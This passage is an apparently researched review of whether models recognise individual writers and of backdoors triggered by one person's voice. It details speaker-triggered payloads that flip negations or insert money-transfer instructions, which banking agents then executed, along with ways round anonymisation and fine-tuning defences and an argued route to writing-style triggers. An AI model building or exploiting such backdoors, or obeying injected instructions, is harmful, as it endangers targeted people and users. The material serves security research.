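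A model's explanation may not reflect how it identified a writer, even when the facts it cites are true. Piper found many of the explanations absurd. Claude's explanation for one answer was that effective altruists famously love the film under review, which Piper doubted. Desai and colleagues had a model with web search check the outside facts that four models cited when attributing ICML reviews, and it found that 96% of those it could assess were correct. Explanations for correct answers also tended to include comments on prior research or technical reasoning, while those for wrong answers tended to include comments on the review's layout.

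### Recognising someone the model has never read

A language model can judge whether the same person wrote two texts even if it doesn't know the writer and so couldn't name them. This is called authorship verification. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) does it with an ordinary language model and no extra training. A language model assigns a probability to each word of a text, given the words before it. The method uses those probabilities to measure how well the style of one text carries over to the other, and assumes that it carries over better when both have the same author.

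With models of similar size, this method clearly beat methods that ask the model for a verdict. In most settings, with large enough models, it matched or outperformed systems trained specifically to compare authors. Accuracy improved steadily with model size, and the method also worked well in languages other than English. So a model can hold more information about style than appears in its answers.

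A language model can also learn about a writer from scratch. Researchers found in 2025 that a small language model trained on a single author's works predicts that author's other writing best. The author doesn't need to be famous, but this approach requires a separate model for each writer and a large amount of their text.

Until recently, models were poor at the reverse task, imitating a particular writer. According to Desai and colleagues, a 2025 study by Wang and others found that models such as GPT-4o struggled to copy the style of everyday writers from a few samples. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write two comments in the style of each of 565 Reddit users, given only the username and the forum. They then showed Opus 5.5 the imitations and asked who had written them. It named the intended user for at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 users it knew well and had already recognised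 from real comments, and for none of the 149 users it neither knew nor recognised.

The experiment shows that for some ordinary people, Opus 5.5 has learned to connect name and writing style, and can go from either one to the other. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so the experiment can't show that they would fool a human reader.

### Traces of the author inside a model

All of this evidence comes from models' outputs. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues, 2026) examines activations instead. It studies encoders, which turn a text into a set of numbers and don't write anything. Several copies of one small encoder had learned to give a high similarity score to two passages by the same team of researchers. The two passages came from different papers, and the passages by other teams used as wrong answers came from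 the same academic field, so shared vocabulary was of little use.

The copies calculated the score differently. One averaged its activations over the whole passage before comparing, while another compared the passages token by token. The token-by-token copy retrieved 48.5% of the matching passages among its top 20 results, and the averaging copy retrieved 12.1%. Kulumba and colleagues wanted to know whether the better copy had learned more about style.

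Linear probes could read average word length, punctuation and the rates of particular function words about equally well from every copy and from an off-the-shelf encoder with no training on authorship. In each model, the best probe for word length explained about 58% of the variation, and the best probe for the frequency of "the" explained about 50%. These stylistic features were therefore apparently present from the start, and the copies differed in how well they used them.

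Kulumba and colleagues then used activation patching to find the layer at which authorship begins to affect the score. They processed a passage by the wrong team, replaced the activations at one layer with those from a passage by the right team, and checked whether the model now ranked the two correctly. The swap worked reliably from layer 10 of 23 in the averaging copy, and from layer 15 or 16 in the copies that compared smaller pieces. These layer numbers need some caution because the swap, as described, replaces everything at a given layer, which should reproduce the right team's result whichever layer is chosen. The experiment also tested teams rather than individuals, and it included no chat models.

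Two small chat models feature in work by Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes, in order to push its output in some direction. To find a vector for an author, the researchers took a sample of the author's writing and had the model rewrite it with one aspect reversed, such as its tone or its use of figurative language. They then subtracted the average activations for the rewrite from those for text in the author's style:

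$$s=h(y^{+})-h(y^{-})$$

Here y⁺ is the text in the author's style, y⁻ is the rewrite, and h gives the average activations at a chosen layer. Adding the combined vectors for four aspects while the model wrote made its output more like the author's. In a test on Reddit posts, human judges preferred this output to that of TinyStyler, a system trained for this purpose, in 114 of the 185 comparisons where they had a preference.

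The vectors for different aspects of one author's style had a large component in common. After that component was removed, 60% of the pairs of vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, but what remained still carried information about style. Adding it to the common component raised a measure of similarity to the author from 0.27 to 0.34, and subtracting it lowered the measure to 0.15. These models therefore represent an author's style along several directions, some of them partly opposed, so a defender may not find a single feature for "written by Ines".

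It is less clear that the common component represents the author. People wrote the author's samples and a language model wrote the rewrites, so the component may partly capture the difference between human and machine text. Tran, Bao and Carpuat warn that it could reflect the model that produced the rewrites. They also didn't test whether one author's vector can distinguish that author's texts from everyone else's, which would be more relevant to a trigger.

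### What models encode about the user

More studies have tested whether models recognise a user's attributes, such as age or gender, than whether they recognise an individual writer. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), users introduced themselves to a chatbot, with or without stating their demographic group. Linear probes on the model's activations identified the group with 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers in every model tested, which suggests that the introductions made it obvious.

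*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) reports more modest results. On two collections of conversations, probes for users' demographics in a Gemma and a Llama model generally beat both chance and always guessing the most common group, but only in some of the later layers. In one test, a larger model, Kimi, was asked directly for the user's attributes and did better than guessing the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. Traits that researchers can detect in invented conversations may be much harder to detect in ordinary ones.

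*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) covers 13 user attributes in three open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The study compresses a model's activations into a smaller "user vector" and trains probes on both the original activations and the vector. The probes were almost as accurate on the vector, so the information about the user fits into a small part of the activations.

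But a high probe score can be misleading, because the probe may only be picking up words that a much simpler program could have found in the text. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes to correct for this by placing each score between a floor and a ceiling:

$$U=\frac{R^2_{\text{probe}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}}-R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

Each R² is the share of variation that a predictor explains. The floor is the R² that simple features of the input can achieve, and the ceiling is the highest R² that the full input allows. If a probe scores 0.80, word counts alone score 0.75 and the best possible score is 0.95, the probe has recovered only a quarter of what the model could have worked out beyond the word counts.

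Garg applied this idea to an influential 2024 study that concluded that chat models represent the demographics of their users. The wording of the conversations predicted those attributes about as well as the probes did, so the original scores can't establish that the models had formed a representation of the user, though they don't rule it out. *Represented but misread* (2026) takes a similar precaution with its probes for authorship information in six model families. It compares them with classifiers that see only character sequences, word sequences or surface statistics such as text length and punctuation, and with a probe on the input before the network has processed it.

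None of these studies trained a probe to distinguish one user from all others. To show that the model has a concept of Ines as a person, a probe would have to identify her more accurately than a classifier that counts her double dots, missing capitals and uses of "wee".

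## A direct test with a person's voice

A model that can recognise someone has a personal backdoor only if training has tied a behaviour to that recognition. In October 2026, Krčo and colleagues at Imperial College London built such a backdoor using voices. They assumed a passive attacker and trained speech models to produce a payload when one chosen actor speaks, whatever the actor says, and to respond normally to everyone else.

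### Earlier audio backdoors

Most earlier audio backdoors need someone to add a sound to the recording. Koffas and Conti (2021), in *Can You Hear It?*, used ultrasound, which people can't hear, and reached a 100% activation rate by poisoning less than 1% of the training data. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes a backdoor in OpenAI's transcription model, Whisper, triggered by environmental sounds. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026), in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*, used noises such as a siren or a barking dog, which an attacker could play near the microphone at any time.

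Other attacks alter the speech itself. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, tested several alterations on three audio language models, which take sound as well as text. On their main benchmark, the average activation rate was 100% for changes in speed, 51% for accent and 5% for volume. Chen, Xu and colleagues, in *Devil in the Room*, used a room's acoustics as the trigger. *GDBack* (2026) describes an attacker who filters a recording so that a speaker-identification system mistakes one person for another, which makes the target's identity the result of the attack rather than its trigger.

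The closest earlier work is *VSVC* (2022), which uses a real speaker's timbre as the trigger. But the attacker has to run each recording through voice-conversion software to give it that timbre, as in the similar attack in *Fake the Real* (2023).

Krčo and colleagues write that existing audio backdoors require an attacker to introduce the trigger when the model is in use. Xin, Lyu and Ma (2026) describe at least one partial exception in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*. They chose everyday sounds as triggers and point out that these will activate the backdoor whenever they occur. A passive attacker could use such a trigger, but a common noise doesn't identify a particular person.

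A defence that filters out everything except speech stopped most of the attacks in *Hidden in Plain Sound* and cut the activation rate of Lin and colleagues' noise trigger from 89% to about 1%. But it can't remove a trigger that is the speaker's own voice.

### Two phases of training

A transcription model can retain some information about the speaker, even though it should write down the same words whoever says them. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) reports that linear probes could detect a speaker's gender in the activations of Whisper's encoder, the part of the model that processes the sound before another part writes the text.

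How well a probe can identify the speaker depends on what the model was last trained to do. In *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes did worse towards the later layers of a model tuned for transcription, and better towards the later layers of one tuned to tell speakers apart.

Krčo and colleagues use this in a two-phase training process. They first train the model to distinguish between speakers, which makes identity easier to read from its activations. They then train it to produce the payload in response to one person's speech and correct transcripts for everyone else's. As a control, they give some models the same total amount of training but skip the first phase.

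The test covered dedicated transcription models (Nvidia's Parakeet and three sizes of Whisper) and four audio language models (three from the Qwen family and Mistral's Voxtral). The main target was Judi Dench, and the others were Dev Patel, Michael Sheen, Naomi Watts and Ryan Gosling.

The attack worked with two minutes of a target's real speech, supplemented with synthetic speech in a cloned version of the voice. For Dench on Whisper-medium, adding the synthetic speech raised the activation rate from 72.6% to 90.2%, while using six minutes of real speech instead of two made almost no difference. The method doesn't depend on the targets' fame, because the attacker supplies all the speech the model needs to learn the voice. Models recognise writers, by contrast, mainly when their training data includes a lot of the writer's work.

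### Why the recordings must be new

The targets' speech comes from VoxCeleb2, a collection of more than a million clips cut from about 150,000 YouTube recordings of celebrities. Clips from the same recording share a microphone, a room and background noise. A backdoor trained on a few interviews with Dench could therefore respond to the studio rather than her voice and still score well on other clips from the same interviews.

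Speaker-recognition systems do pick up such cues. *Probing the Information Encoded in X-vectors* (2019) examined x-vectors, the lists of numbers that some of these systems use to summarise a voice. A classifier given only an x-vector identified the correct recording session, out of 848, about 45% of the time. In most of its errors, it chose another session with the same speaker.

*VoxSRC 2019* (2019), by the organisers of an annual competition based on VoxCeleb, notes that two clips from the same session are easier to match than clips from different sessions, and announces that later competitions would leave out same-session pairs. In *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge*, Huh, Chung and colleagues (2024) add that clips of different speakers in the training data mostly come from different videos, so a system might tell speakers apart by background sound instead of voice.

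Krčo and colleagues tested the Dench backdoor on 190 clips from 20 sessions held out of training, so it can't have memorised those recordings. It could still respond to something common to Dench's interviews but absent from other people's. Testing it on speech by other people in the same videos would be a good further check. Huh and colleagues describe how the competition built pairs of different speakers from the same video in 2022.

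### Activation rates for five speakers

In the main test, the payload replaces the whole transcript with a fixed phrase. For Dench, the activation rate was 90.2% on Whisper-medium and 97.0% on Parakeet. The false activation rates on other speakers in VoxCeleb2 were 1.7% and 0%, respectively.

The Whisper figures are averages over three training runs, with standard deviations of 14.3 percentage points for the 90.2% figure and 2.9 points for the false activation rate. Since no run can exceed 100%, the larger deviation means that one run reached only about 74% and the other two at least 96%. The false activation rate comes from 80 clips per run, and its average and standard deviation are consistent with four false activations in one run and none in the other two.

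Dench was a favourable case compared with the other four targets. The table gives activation rates on each target's real speech, with standard deviations over three runs for Whisper-medium.

| Target | Whisper-medium | Whisper-large | Parakeet | Qwen2.5-Omni 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judi Dench | 90.2% ± 14.3 | 99.5% | 97.0% | 92.4% |
| Michael Sheen | 67.7% ± 6.6 | 91.7% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Ryan Gosling | 61.5% ± 17.6 | 88.7% | 54.6% | 26.8% |
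| Naomi Watts | 53.2% ± 11.5 | 70.7% | 74.1% | 43.1% |
| Dev Patel | 49.9% ± 25.1 | 96.0% | 80.8% | 8.5% |

How easy a voice is to target can depend on the model. Sheen has the second-highest rate on Whisper-medium and the lowest on Parakeet. Dench has the highest rate on every model, perhaps because her voice is distinctive or because Krčo and colleagues developed the method on her, but five targets are too few to tell. For the other four, the average rate rose with the size of the Whisper model, from 26% on the small to 60% on the medium and 87% on the large. The audio language models averaged between 18% and 32%, and the largest had the lowest average.

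The Qwen backdoors aimed at Dench also activated wrongly much more often on FLEURS, a standard test set of read speech, than on other speakers in VoxCeleb2. The false activation rate on VoxCeleb2 was 3.8% for both the 3B and 7B models, but on FLEURS the payload appeared on 26.1% of recordings for the 3B model and 19.5% for the 7B model. It appeared on none for Whisper-medium and Parakeet. Krčo and colleagues suggest that the accompanying text prompt weakens the link to the speaker, and that the second phase overwrites part of the models' original training.

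An owner would notice this quickly. On FLEURS, the share of words that the 3B model got wrong rose from 5.9% to 30.9%. The false activations alone would account for most of that rise, because replacing a transcript with a fixed phrase makes nearly every word wrong. Whisper-medium's error rate on FLEURS roughly doubled to 13%, although it never produced the payload there. Parakeet's error rate rose by less than two percentage points on every test set.

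Sound quality also affected the trigger. On Whisper-medium, background noise lowered the activation rate for Dench to 81.4%, and a moderate echo lowered it to 83.5%. Telephone-quality sound lowered it to 53.2%, with a standard deviation of 49 points across three runs. A spread that wide means the backdoor almost never activated in one run and almost always did in another, so an attacker targeting someone over the phone couldn't rely on the average.

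### People who sound like the target

Krčo and colleagues tested selectivity with three kinds of hard negative: speakers of the same gender as the target, speakers with the same accent, and the speakers whose voices a separate speaker-recognition model rated most similar to the target's. Each group had 16 speakers with 20 clips each. A fourth group, of about the same size, consisted of random speakers.

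False activations were rare overall but varied widely by target. Sheen's backdoor almost never activated for anyone else. On Whisper-medium, Watts's backdoor activated on 10.9% of clips by the most similar speakers, compared with 0.8% in the ordinary test, and 10 of the 16 speakers triggered it at least once. Dench's backdoor activated on 2.8% of clips by similar speakers on Whisper-medium and 7.2% on Whisper-large, so the larger model's higher activation rate came with more false activations.

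The mistakes were often concentrated in a few people. On Whisper-large, the Dench backdoor activated on 22 of the 320 clips (about 7%) by speakers with her accent. All 22 came from two of the 16 speakers, and they made up more than half of those two speakers' 40 clips. Similarity to the target's voice didn't fully explain who triggered the backdoor, since some speakers with very similar voices never did.

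Biometrics researchers have long known that a system can easily confuse some people with many others, and they call these people "wolves". *Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) shows why wolves distort error rates. A common way to set a matching threshold treats every comparison as independent, although one wolf affects many comparisons. In Khazem's tests, which used images rather than voices, this method let through up to 2.87 times as many false matches as intended.

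In a test for a speaker-activated backdoor, the number of speakers matters more than the number of clips because activations cluster by speaker. If none of 16 similar speakers sets off the backdoor, about 17% of such speakers could still do so. Clustering also makes the affected speakers likely to discover the backdoor, since a person who loses half of her transcripts will complain, whereas a 7% failure rate spread evenly over a service's users would look like an occasional glitch.

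### Payloads that depend on what the target says

The first training phase was unnecessary for the fixed phrase. Models that skipped it had an activation rate of 84.9% for Dench on Whisper-medium. Krčo and colleagues report two rates for the two-phase models, 83.5% in their discussion of this comparison and 90.2% in their main results. Neither clearly differs from 84.9%, given the spread of 13 to 16 points.

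They argue that the first phase still makes the backdoor stealthier. The evidence for this is good on accuracy but weak on selectivity. Models without the first phase got 5.4% of words wrong on LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings, compared with about 4.2% for two-phase models and 3.5% for the original model. Models without the first phase also activated falsely on six of 240 clips (2.5%) over three runs, while the two-phase models did so on either none or four, depending on which of the published figures is right. A comparison on similar voices would be more informative.

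The first phase mattered much more when the payload depended on the target's words. In this test, the backdoored model had to transcribe Dench's speech accurately except for adding or removing a negation. If Ines Calder were the target and dictated "I didn't agree to the new rent", the transcript would read "I did agree to the new rent", and nobody who saw only the transcript would notice anything odd.

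| Whisper-medium, target Dench | Negation changed in her speech | Negation changed in other people's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.4% | 0% |
| Both phases | 35.0% ± 10.5 | 1.6% ± 1.4 |
| Without the first phase | 12.6% ± 4.8 | 4.0% ± 4.9 |

Krčo and colleagues write that false activations stayed at 1.6% without the first phase, but their table gives 4.0%. The difference in activation is clear with either figure. They suggest that a model can learn to output a constant phrase from any features of the voice it finds. To change a sentence according to who is speaking, it needs the speaker's identity in a form it can combine with grammar. The training signal is also sparser, because only a word or two of each transcript differs from the correct one.

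Even with both phases, the altered model transcribed poorly. Its word error rate rose from 6.7% to 19.7% on FLEURS and from 12.5% to 20.4% on VoxPopuli, a set of speeches from the European Parliament. A backdoor that reverses a third of the target's suitable sentences could do serious harm, but few owners would keep a model that makes so many other mistakes.

A third payload added an instruction to transfer money to the end of an otherwise normal transcript. Whisper-medium inserted it for 93.2% of Dench's clips and 1.7% of other people's, while the rates for Qwen2.5-Omni 3B were 77.4% and 3.3%. The researchers then passed the transcripts to agents that had no backdoor, in a simulated banking environment. When Whisper's transcript contained the instruction, the agents made the transfer in 47.9% (Claude Haiku) to 82.3% (Claude Opus) of cases. Multiplying these rates by Whisper's 93.2% insertion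 rate gives a very rough estimate that 45% to 77% of Dench's clips would lead to a transfer. The instruction reached the agents as part of the user's own message, so nothing marked it as suspicious, though a person reading the transcript would see it immediately.

### What changed inside the model

Krčo and colleagues trained linear probes on the final encoder layer of models with and without the first phase. In both cases, the probes distinguished the target from other speakers with about 98% accuracy, so the first phase didn't add the information needed to do this.

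Training in two phases made the target speaker's identity more prominent in the model's activations. The first principal component of a set of activations is the direction in which they vary most. Whether the speaker was the target accounted for 72% of the variation along this direction in the two-phase model, compared with less than 1% in the one-phase model. The separation between the target and other speakers appeared in the last third of the encoder's layers, and it was already present after the first phase, before any training on the payload.

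A probe can easily find information that has little effect on the overall pattern of activations. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) reports this for speaking style in an ordinary Whisper model. The model's activations for different styles were almost identical by a standard similarity measure, yet a probe on the last layer distinguished seven styles with about 83% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing.

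A backdoor can work even when its trigger isn't prominent in the model's activations. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) trained speech language models to respond to a typewriter click, which triggered the backdoor more than 90% of the time for most tasks and encoders. When they sorted recordings into two groups by their activations, the groups mostly reflected the speaker's gender rather than the presence of the click. The one-phase speaker backdoors were also triggered often, even though the target's identity hardly showed in the main direction.

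Krčo and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the two-phase backdoor uses what the encoder learned. They took 16 clips of the target on which the two-phase model produced the payload and the one-phase model did not. To test sufficiency, they copied the activations of one late encoder layer from the two-phase model into the same layer of the one-phase model, which then produced the payload on 12 of the 16 clips. To test necessity, they copied activations from the one-phase model into the two-phase model, and doing this for any layer from the seventh onwards removed the payload.

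The 12 successes are informative because the rest of the one-phase model, including the part that writes the text, was unchanged. That part could evidently produce the payload on these clips, but the one-phase encoder had failed to give it the right signal. The necessity result is less surprising because the researchers had picked clips on which the one-phase model's activations don't lead to the payload, and swapping layers between two separately trained models may disrupt the output for other reasons. It would help to know whether the patched model still transcribed the clips correctly.

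Krčo and colleagues conclude that the direction for the target's identity is causally necessary for the backdoor. The patching doesn't establish that, because it replaced everything in a layer, including information about the words and background noise. Removing only the identity direction would be a more direct test. The direction also may not represent the voice alone. In the two-phase model, real recordings of the target and cloned speech in the same voice formed separate clusters, so the activations must also reflect some difference between real and synthetic recordings.

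### Further training and disguised voices

Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoor from Whisper. Krčo and colleagues trained backdoored models further on clean speech from VoxPopuli, from VoxCeleb without the target, or from VoxCeleb with the target included. These are the activation rates for the fixed phrase:

| Model and target | Before | VoxPopuli | VoxCeleb without target | VoxCeleb with target |
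|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Patel | 55.4% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Whisper-medium, Watts | 66.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Patel | 41.8% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Watts | 50.9% | 45.7% | 30.2% | 0% |

A defender who uses Whisper therefore doesn't need to know who the target is. Krčo and colleagues call this the most important limitation of their attack, since it confines the threat to models that people use without modifying them. The Qwen backdoor was harder to remove without the target's own speech, and a defender who doesn't know the target can't be sure of including it. The tests also left out the strongest backdoor, which was aimed at Dench.

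Fortier and colleagues saw a similar pattern with their typewriter click. When they kept the poisoned encoder and trained the rest of the system on clean data, the activation rate of a backdoor that changed the transcript fell from 99.2% to 0%, while the rate for one that changed the speaker's perceived emotion fell only to 63.5%. They suspect that a false transcript conflicts sharply with the clean training data, whereas several emotions can plausibly fit the same recording. If so, a backdoor that changes only a negation might survive better than one that replaces the whole transcript. Audio backdoors can be durable. The one Yun and colleagues built survived fine-tuning for a range of tasks, although extensive retraining of the whole model could weaken it.

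The second defence was voice anonymisation. *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024) defines this as processing a recording so that it sounds like a different speaker. Krčo and colleagues tried two methods. The McAdams method shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but keeps the speaker's rhythm and intonation. ASR-BN generates a new recording of the same words in another voice. The McAdams method cut activation rates for Patel and Watts to 3–13% on Whisper-medium and Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, and ASR-BN cut them to below 1%.

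The researchers conclude that an attacker who expects the anonymisation can evade it by including anonymised speech from the target in the backdoor's training. When they did this, activation rates on anonymised speech rose to between 74% and 99% for the McAdams method and between 53% and 91% for ASR-BN.

In seven of the eight combinations of model, target and method, the retrained backdoor activated more often on the disguised voice than the original backdoor had on the real one. For Watts on Whisper-medium, the rate was 99.1% with the McAdams method, compared with 66.4% for her unaltered voice. Disguising a voice should make the speaker harder to recognise, so the models may partly have learned the sound of the anonymiser. If so, the backdoor would also activate for other people who use the same software, but the published comparison gives activation rates only for the targets.

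## From recognising a writer to triggering on one

No published experiment appears to have tied a language model's backdoor to one author's natural writing. The closest ones used a speaker's voice, a literary style or the layout that a code formatter produces. Whether Ines Calder's writing could be a trigger therefore has to be argued from separate findings, and the argument has five premises:

1. Her writing has features that distinguish it from other people's.
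2. The model represents those features.
3. Training can tie a behaviour to them.
4. The tie carries over to texts she writes later.
5. The behaviour doesn't appear when other people write.

There is fairly good evidence that features identifying a writer exist and that training can use them. Compared with a fixed phrase, a personal trigger is more likely to fail on the person's new texts or to activate for other people.

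### Identifying features in short texts

Large models can name many authors from a page of text, and specialised detectors do well even with people who aren't known for their writing. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts by 400 writers. The detectors were 88% to 91% accurate at judging whether two texts had the same author.

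Those texts averaged more than 300 words, and prompts are much shorter. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, collected real conversations with AI systems. The median user typed 45 words per conversation in general chats and 58 in sessions with coding agents. They then tested whether a provider could match anonymous conversations to users whose older conversations it already had. They set the threshold so that the method wrongly matched no more than 10% of users new to the provider to someone it already knew. The method correctly matched at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of the coding users, but for at most about 10% of the general users.

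The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers only about 30 known users, and programmers often return to the same project. Pham and colleagues removed file paths and repository names, but their method compares embeddings, numerical summaries that reflect a text's subject as well as its style. A backdoor trained on one programmer's sessions could likewise respond to the project instead of the person.

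Ines's message about the back room has 28 words. Suppose a small word makes up 1% of her writing and 0.5% of other people's. It would appear in about 25% of her messages of that length and 13% of theirs, so its presence is only weak evidence of who is typing. A backdoor that combines many such clues could use more of them as a conversation continues, so it might activate only after she has sent several messages.

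AI assistance also makes writers harder to tell apart. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), participants edited AI-generated text to match their personal style. Each edited text still resembled other participants' edited texts more than the participant's own unaided writing. But it was closer to that person's unaided writing than to other participants' unaided writing, so some individual style survived.

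Lighter AI help may do less damage to a writer's recognisable style. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, found that AI editing changed the measured features of human drafts only slightly, though they compared human with AI text and not one author with another. *The Assistant Erased You* (2026) proposes measuring the effect more directly, by how many percentage points an attribution model's accuracy falls after an assistant rewrites the texts. The size of the drop depends on the assistant, the corpus and the attribution model. People presumably type most of their prompts themselves, even when they ask for help with their other writing.

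### What the model represents when nobody asks

A model that can name an author when asked may not identify who is writing when the user asks for something else, such as a letter to her landlord. No study covered here has shown that a chat model keeps track of an individual author during ordinary requests.

There is some evidence that models infer group traits. *Probing Latent Colombian Identity Inferences in Qwen2.5-7B with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a case study that used a tool for translating activations into words. The tool revealed an inference about nationality before any telltale word had appeared in the prompt. But such findings are easy to overrate, because Garg showed that a user's wording alone may predict a trait about as well as a probe does.

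The objection matters less to an attacker than it seems to, because the model can start from separate features of style, such as punctuation habits and the frequency of small words, rather than a ready-made representation of Ines. Kulumba and colleagues could read these features from an encoder that had no training on authorship. Poisoned examples then reward the model for combining them on every input, whether or not anyone asks who wrote it. Transcription doesn't require identifying the speaker either, yet Krčo and colleagues trained several transcription models to act on one person's voice.

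### Tying a behaviour to the features

*Represented but misread* contains the most relevant training experiment, although it concerns human and AI authorship, not individual authors. The activations of six base models separated human-written from AI-written German texts well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts in the wrong order. Adding 2,000 correctly labelled judgements about news texts to a model's fine-tuning data improved its answers about newspaper and textbook passages, so a fairly small amount of training can connect information about authorship to what a model outputs.

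The same training made the answers about chat messages systematically wrong. The model had learned to use a difference between human and AI news writing, and that difference was reversed in chats. If an attacker trained a backdoor on Ines's published articles, the wrong people might similarly trigger it when everyone is typing casual prompts.

Some styles are also difficult to install as triggers. *AdvBDGen* (2024) points out that earlier style attacks didn't guarantee that a chosen style would work, and that their designers simply picked another if one failed. An attacker who wants to reach Ines can't switch to another style. In the voice experiments, average activation rates on one model ranged from 50% to 90% depending on the target, and how easily a model can learn a person's writing probably varies at least as much.

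### Carrying over to new texts

People write differently for different readers, and their habits change over the years. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, measured both effects with texts from a German fan-fiction site, where the same people had written stories, reviews and forum posts over 21 years. Their detectors classified pairs of texts as having the same author or different authors. The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines the share of same-author pairs a detector finds with the share of its "same author" classifications that are correct.

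The best detector, a fine-tuned language model, reached an F1 of up to 0.77 across genres. Half of the pairs had the same author, so a detector that always answered "same author" would score 0.67. Recognising an author across genres is therefore possible but far from reliable, even for a model trained specifically to do it. F1 also fell by up to 0.21 as the time between the two texts grew towards ten years. Texts from 2023 to 2025 were not measurably harder to classify than older ones, despite the spread of AI writing tools.

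An attacker can limit the effect of time by using recent writing. Genre is a bigger problem, because an outsider is more likely to have Ines's public posts than her prompts. Training on a mixture of genres would help, as it did for Kiefer and colleagues' detectors in every cross-genre test. But a private person may not have published enough in even one genre.

A change of topic seems to matter less. Kulumba and colleagues tested whether their encoders could tell which of two passages came from the same team of researchers as a first passage. The two better encoders were wrong 2% of the time when all three passages came from one academic field, and 4% of the time when the correct passage came from a different field and the wrong one came from the same field as the first passage. Each test had only about 50 cases, and every passage came from an academic paper, so the genre did not change.

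### Staying silent for other people

The same encoders did much worse when the wrong passage came from a team that shared at least one member with the right passage's team, choosing wrongly in 34% to 36% of cases. The comparison is a little unfair, since the shared member may have written both passages. It still suggests that telling strangers apart is an easy test, and that the people most likely to trigger Ines's backdoor by accident are those who write like her. If training included too few of them as hard negatives, the model might learn to recognise a category such as "informal Scottish tenants", much as Lamerton and Roger's model learned to recognise a kind of politician.

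Someone could also imitate her. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite emails, text messages and tweets in the style of particular people. The imitations did not evade established verification methods, and some methods rejected them more accurately than they rejected ordinary texts by other people. One reason is that GPT-4o used a more varied vocabulary than the people it imitated.

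A backdoor may be easier to fool than a verification system, because it might have learned only a person's most obvious habits. Zeng and Nini describe Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed her frequent semicolons and copied them. Forensic linguists detected the imitation because he and Debbie used semicolons for different grammatical purposes, but a backdoor that only counted semicolons would have activated for him.

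Quotation is more common than imitation, which is probably rare. If a colleague pastes one of Ines's emails into an assistant and asks for a reply, the input contains her real writing even though she isn't the user. The backdoor would have to detect who is giving the instructions as well as whose style appears in the text.

### Voice and text compared

A voice is a better trigger than a writing style in most respects. It is present in every few seconds of speech, whatever the topic, whereas a short message may contain none of the writer's habits. It is also harder to disguise. Ines would need special software to disguise her voice, but she can change her written style by asking an assistant to rewrite a paragraph.

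Voices are also easier than writing styles to copy for training. Krčo and colleagues could supplement a little real speech with a cloned voice. Wang and colleagues gave six models, including GPT-4o, five samples of an author's writing and asked them to write a new text from a summary. The models partly succeeded at imitating authors in news and email but struggled with blogs and forums, and more samples helped little. Desai and colleagues have since shown that a newer model can recognisably imitate some people whose writing it already knows, but this wouldn't help with someone who has published almost nothing. A backdoor trained on poor imitations of Ines might respond to the imitating model's habits instead of hers.

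A trigger based on Ines's vocabulary has an advantage for an attacker over one based on her voice, because it could work whether she types or speaks. If other software transcribes her speech first, the language model receives her choice of words but not her voice. A trigger that relied on her missing capitals and double dots could work only when she types.

### How many other people would set it off

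Nobody has measured a false activation rate for a backdoor triggered by a personal writing style. Krčo and colleagues report a rate of 1.7% for one of their voice backdoors, and the rate for writing style would probably be higher because a short text reveals much less about a person than their voice does. If everyone sends one input, a 1.7% rate would falsely activate the backdoor for about 3 people in a company of 200 and about 17,000 in a population of a million.

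That rate is per input, and people send more than one. If false activations fall on inputs at random, the chance that a given person triggers the backdoor at least once in *n* inputs is

$$P=1-(1-0.017)^n$$

| Inputs per person | Chance of at least one false activation | Others affected in a company of 200 | Others affected in a population of a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 3 | 17,000 |
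| 10 | 16% | 31 | 158,000 |
| 50 | 58% | 115 | 576,000 |
| 100 | 82% | 163 | 820,000 |

At the other extreme, all the false activations could come from the 1.7% of people who most resemble the target. The number affected would then stay at 3 or 17,000 however much everyone wrote, but those people would get the payload every time. The voice results were in between, with many errors concentrated in a few speakers. Two backdoors with the same false activation rate per input can therefore affect very different numbers of people.

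Pham and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by counting users instead of conversations. Their 10% false acceptance rate means that one new user in ten had at least one conversation that the method attributed to *some* known user. With 1,000 known users and a million new ones, the method would wrongly match about 100,000 people, or roughly 100 for each known user. This is far fewer than 17,000, but at the threshold for that 10% rate, the method recognised at most about a tenth of general users even once. A stricter backdoor trigger would likewise affect fewer bystanders but miss the target more often.

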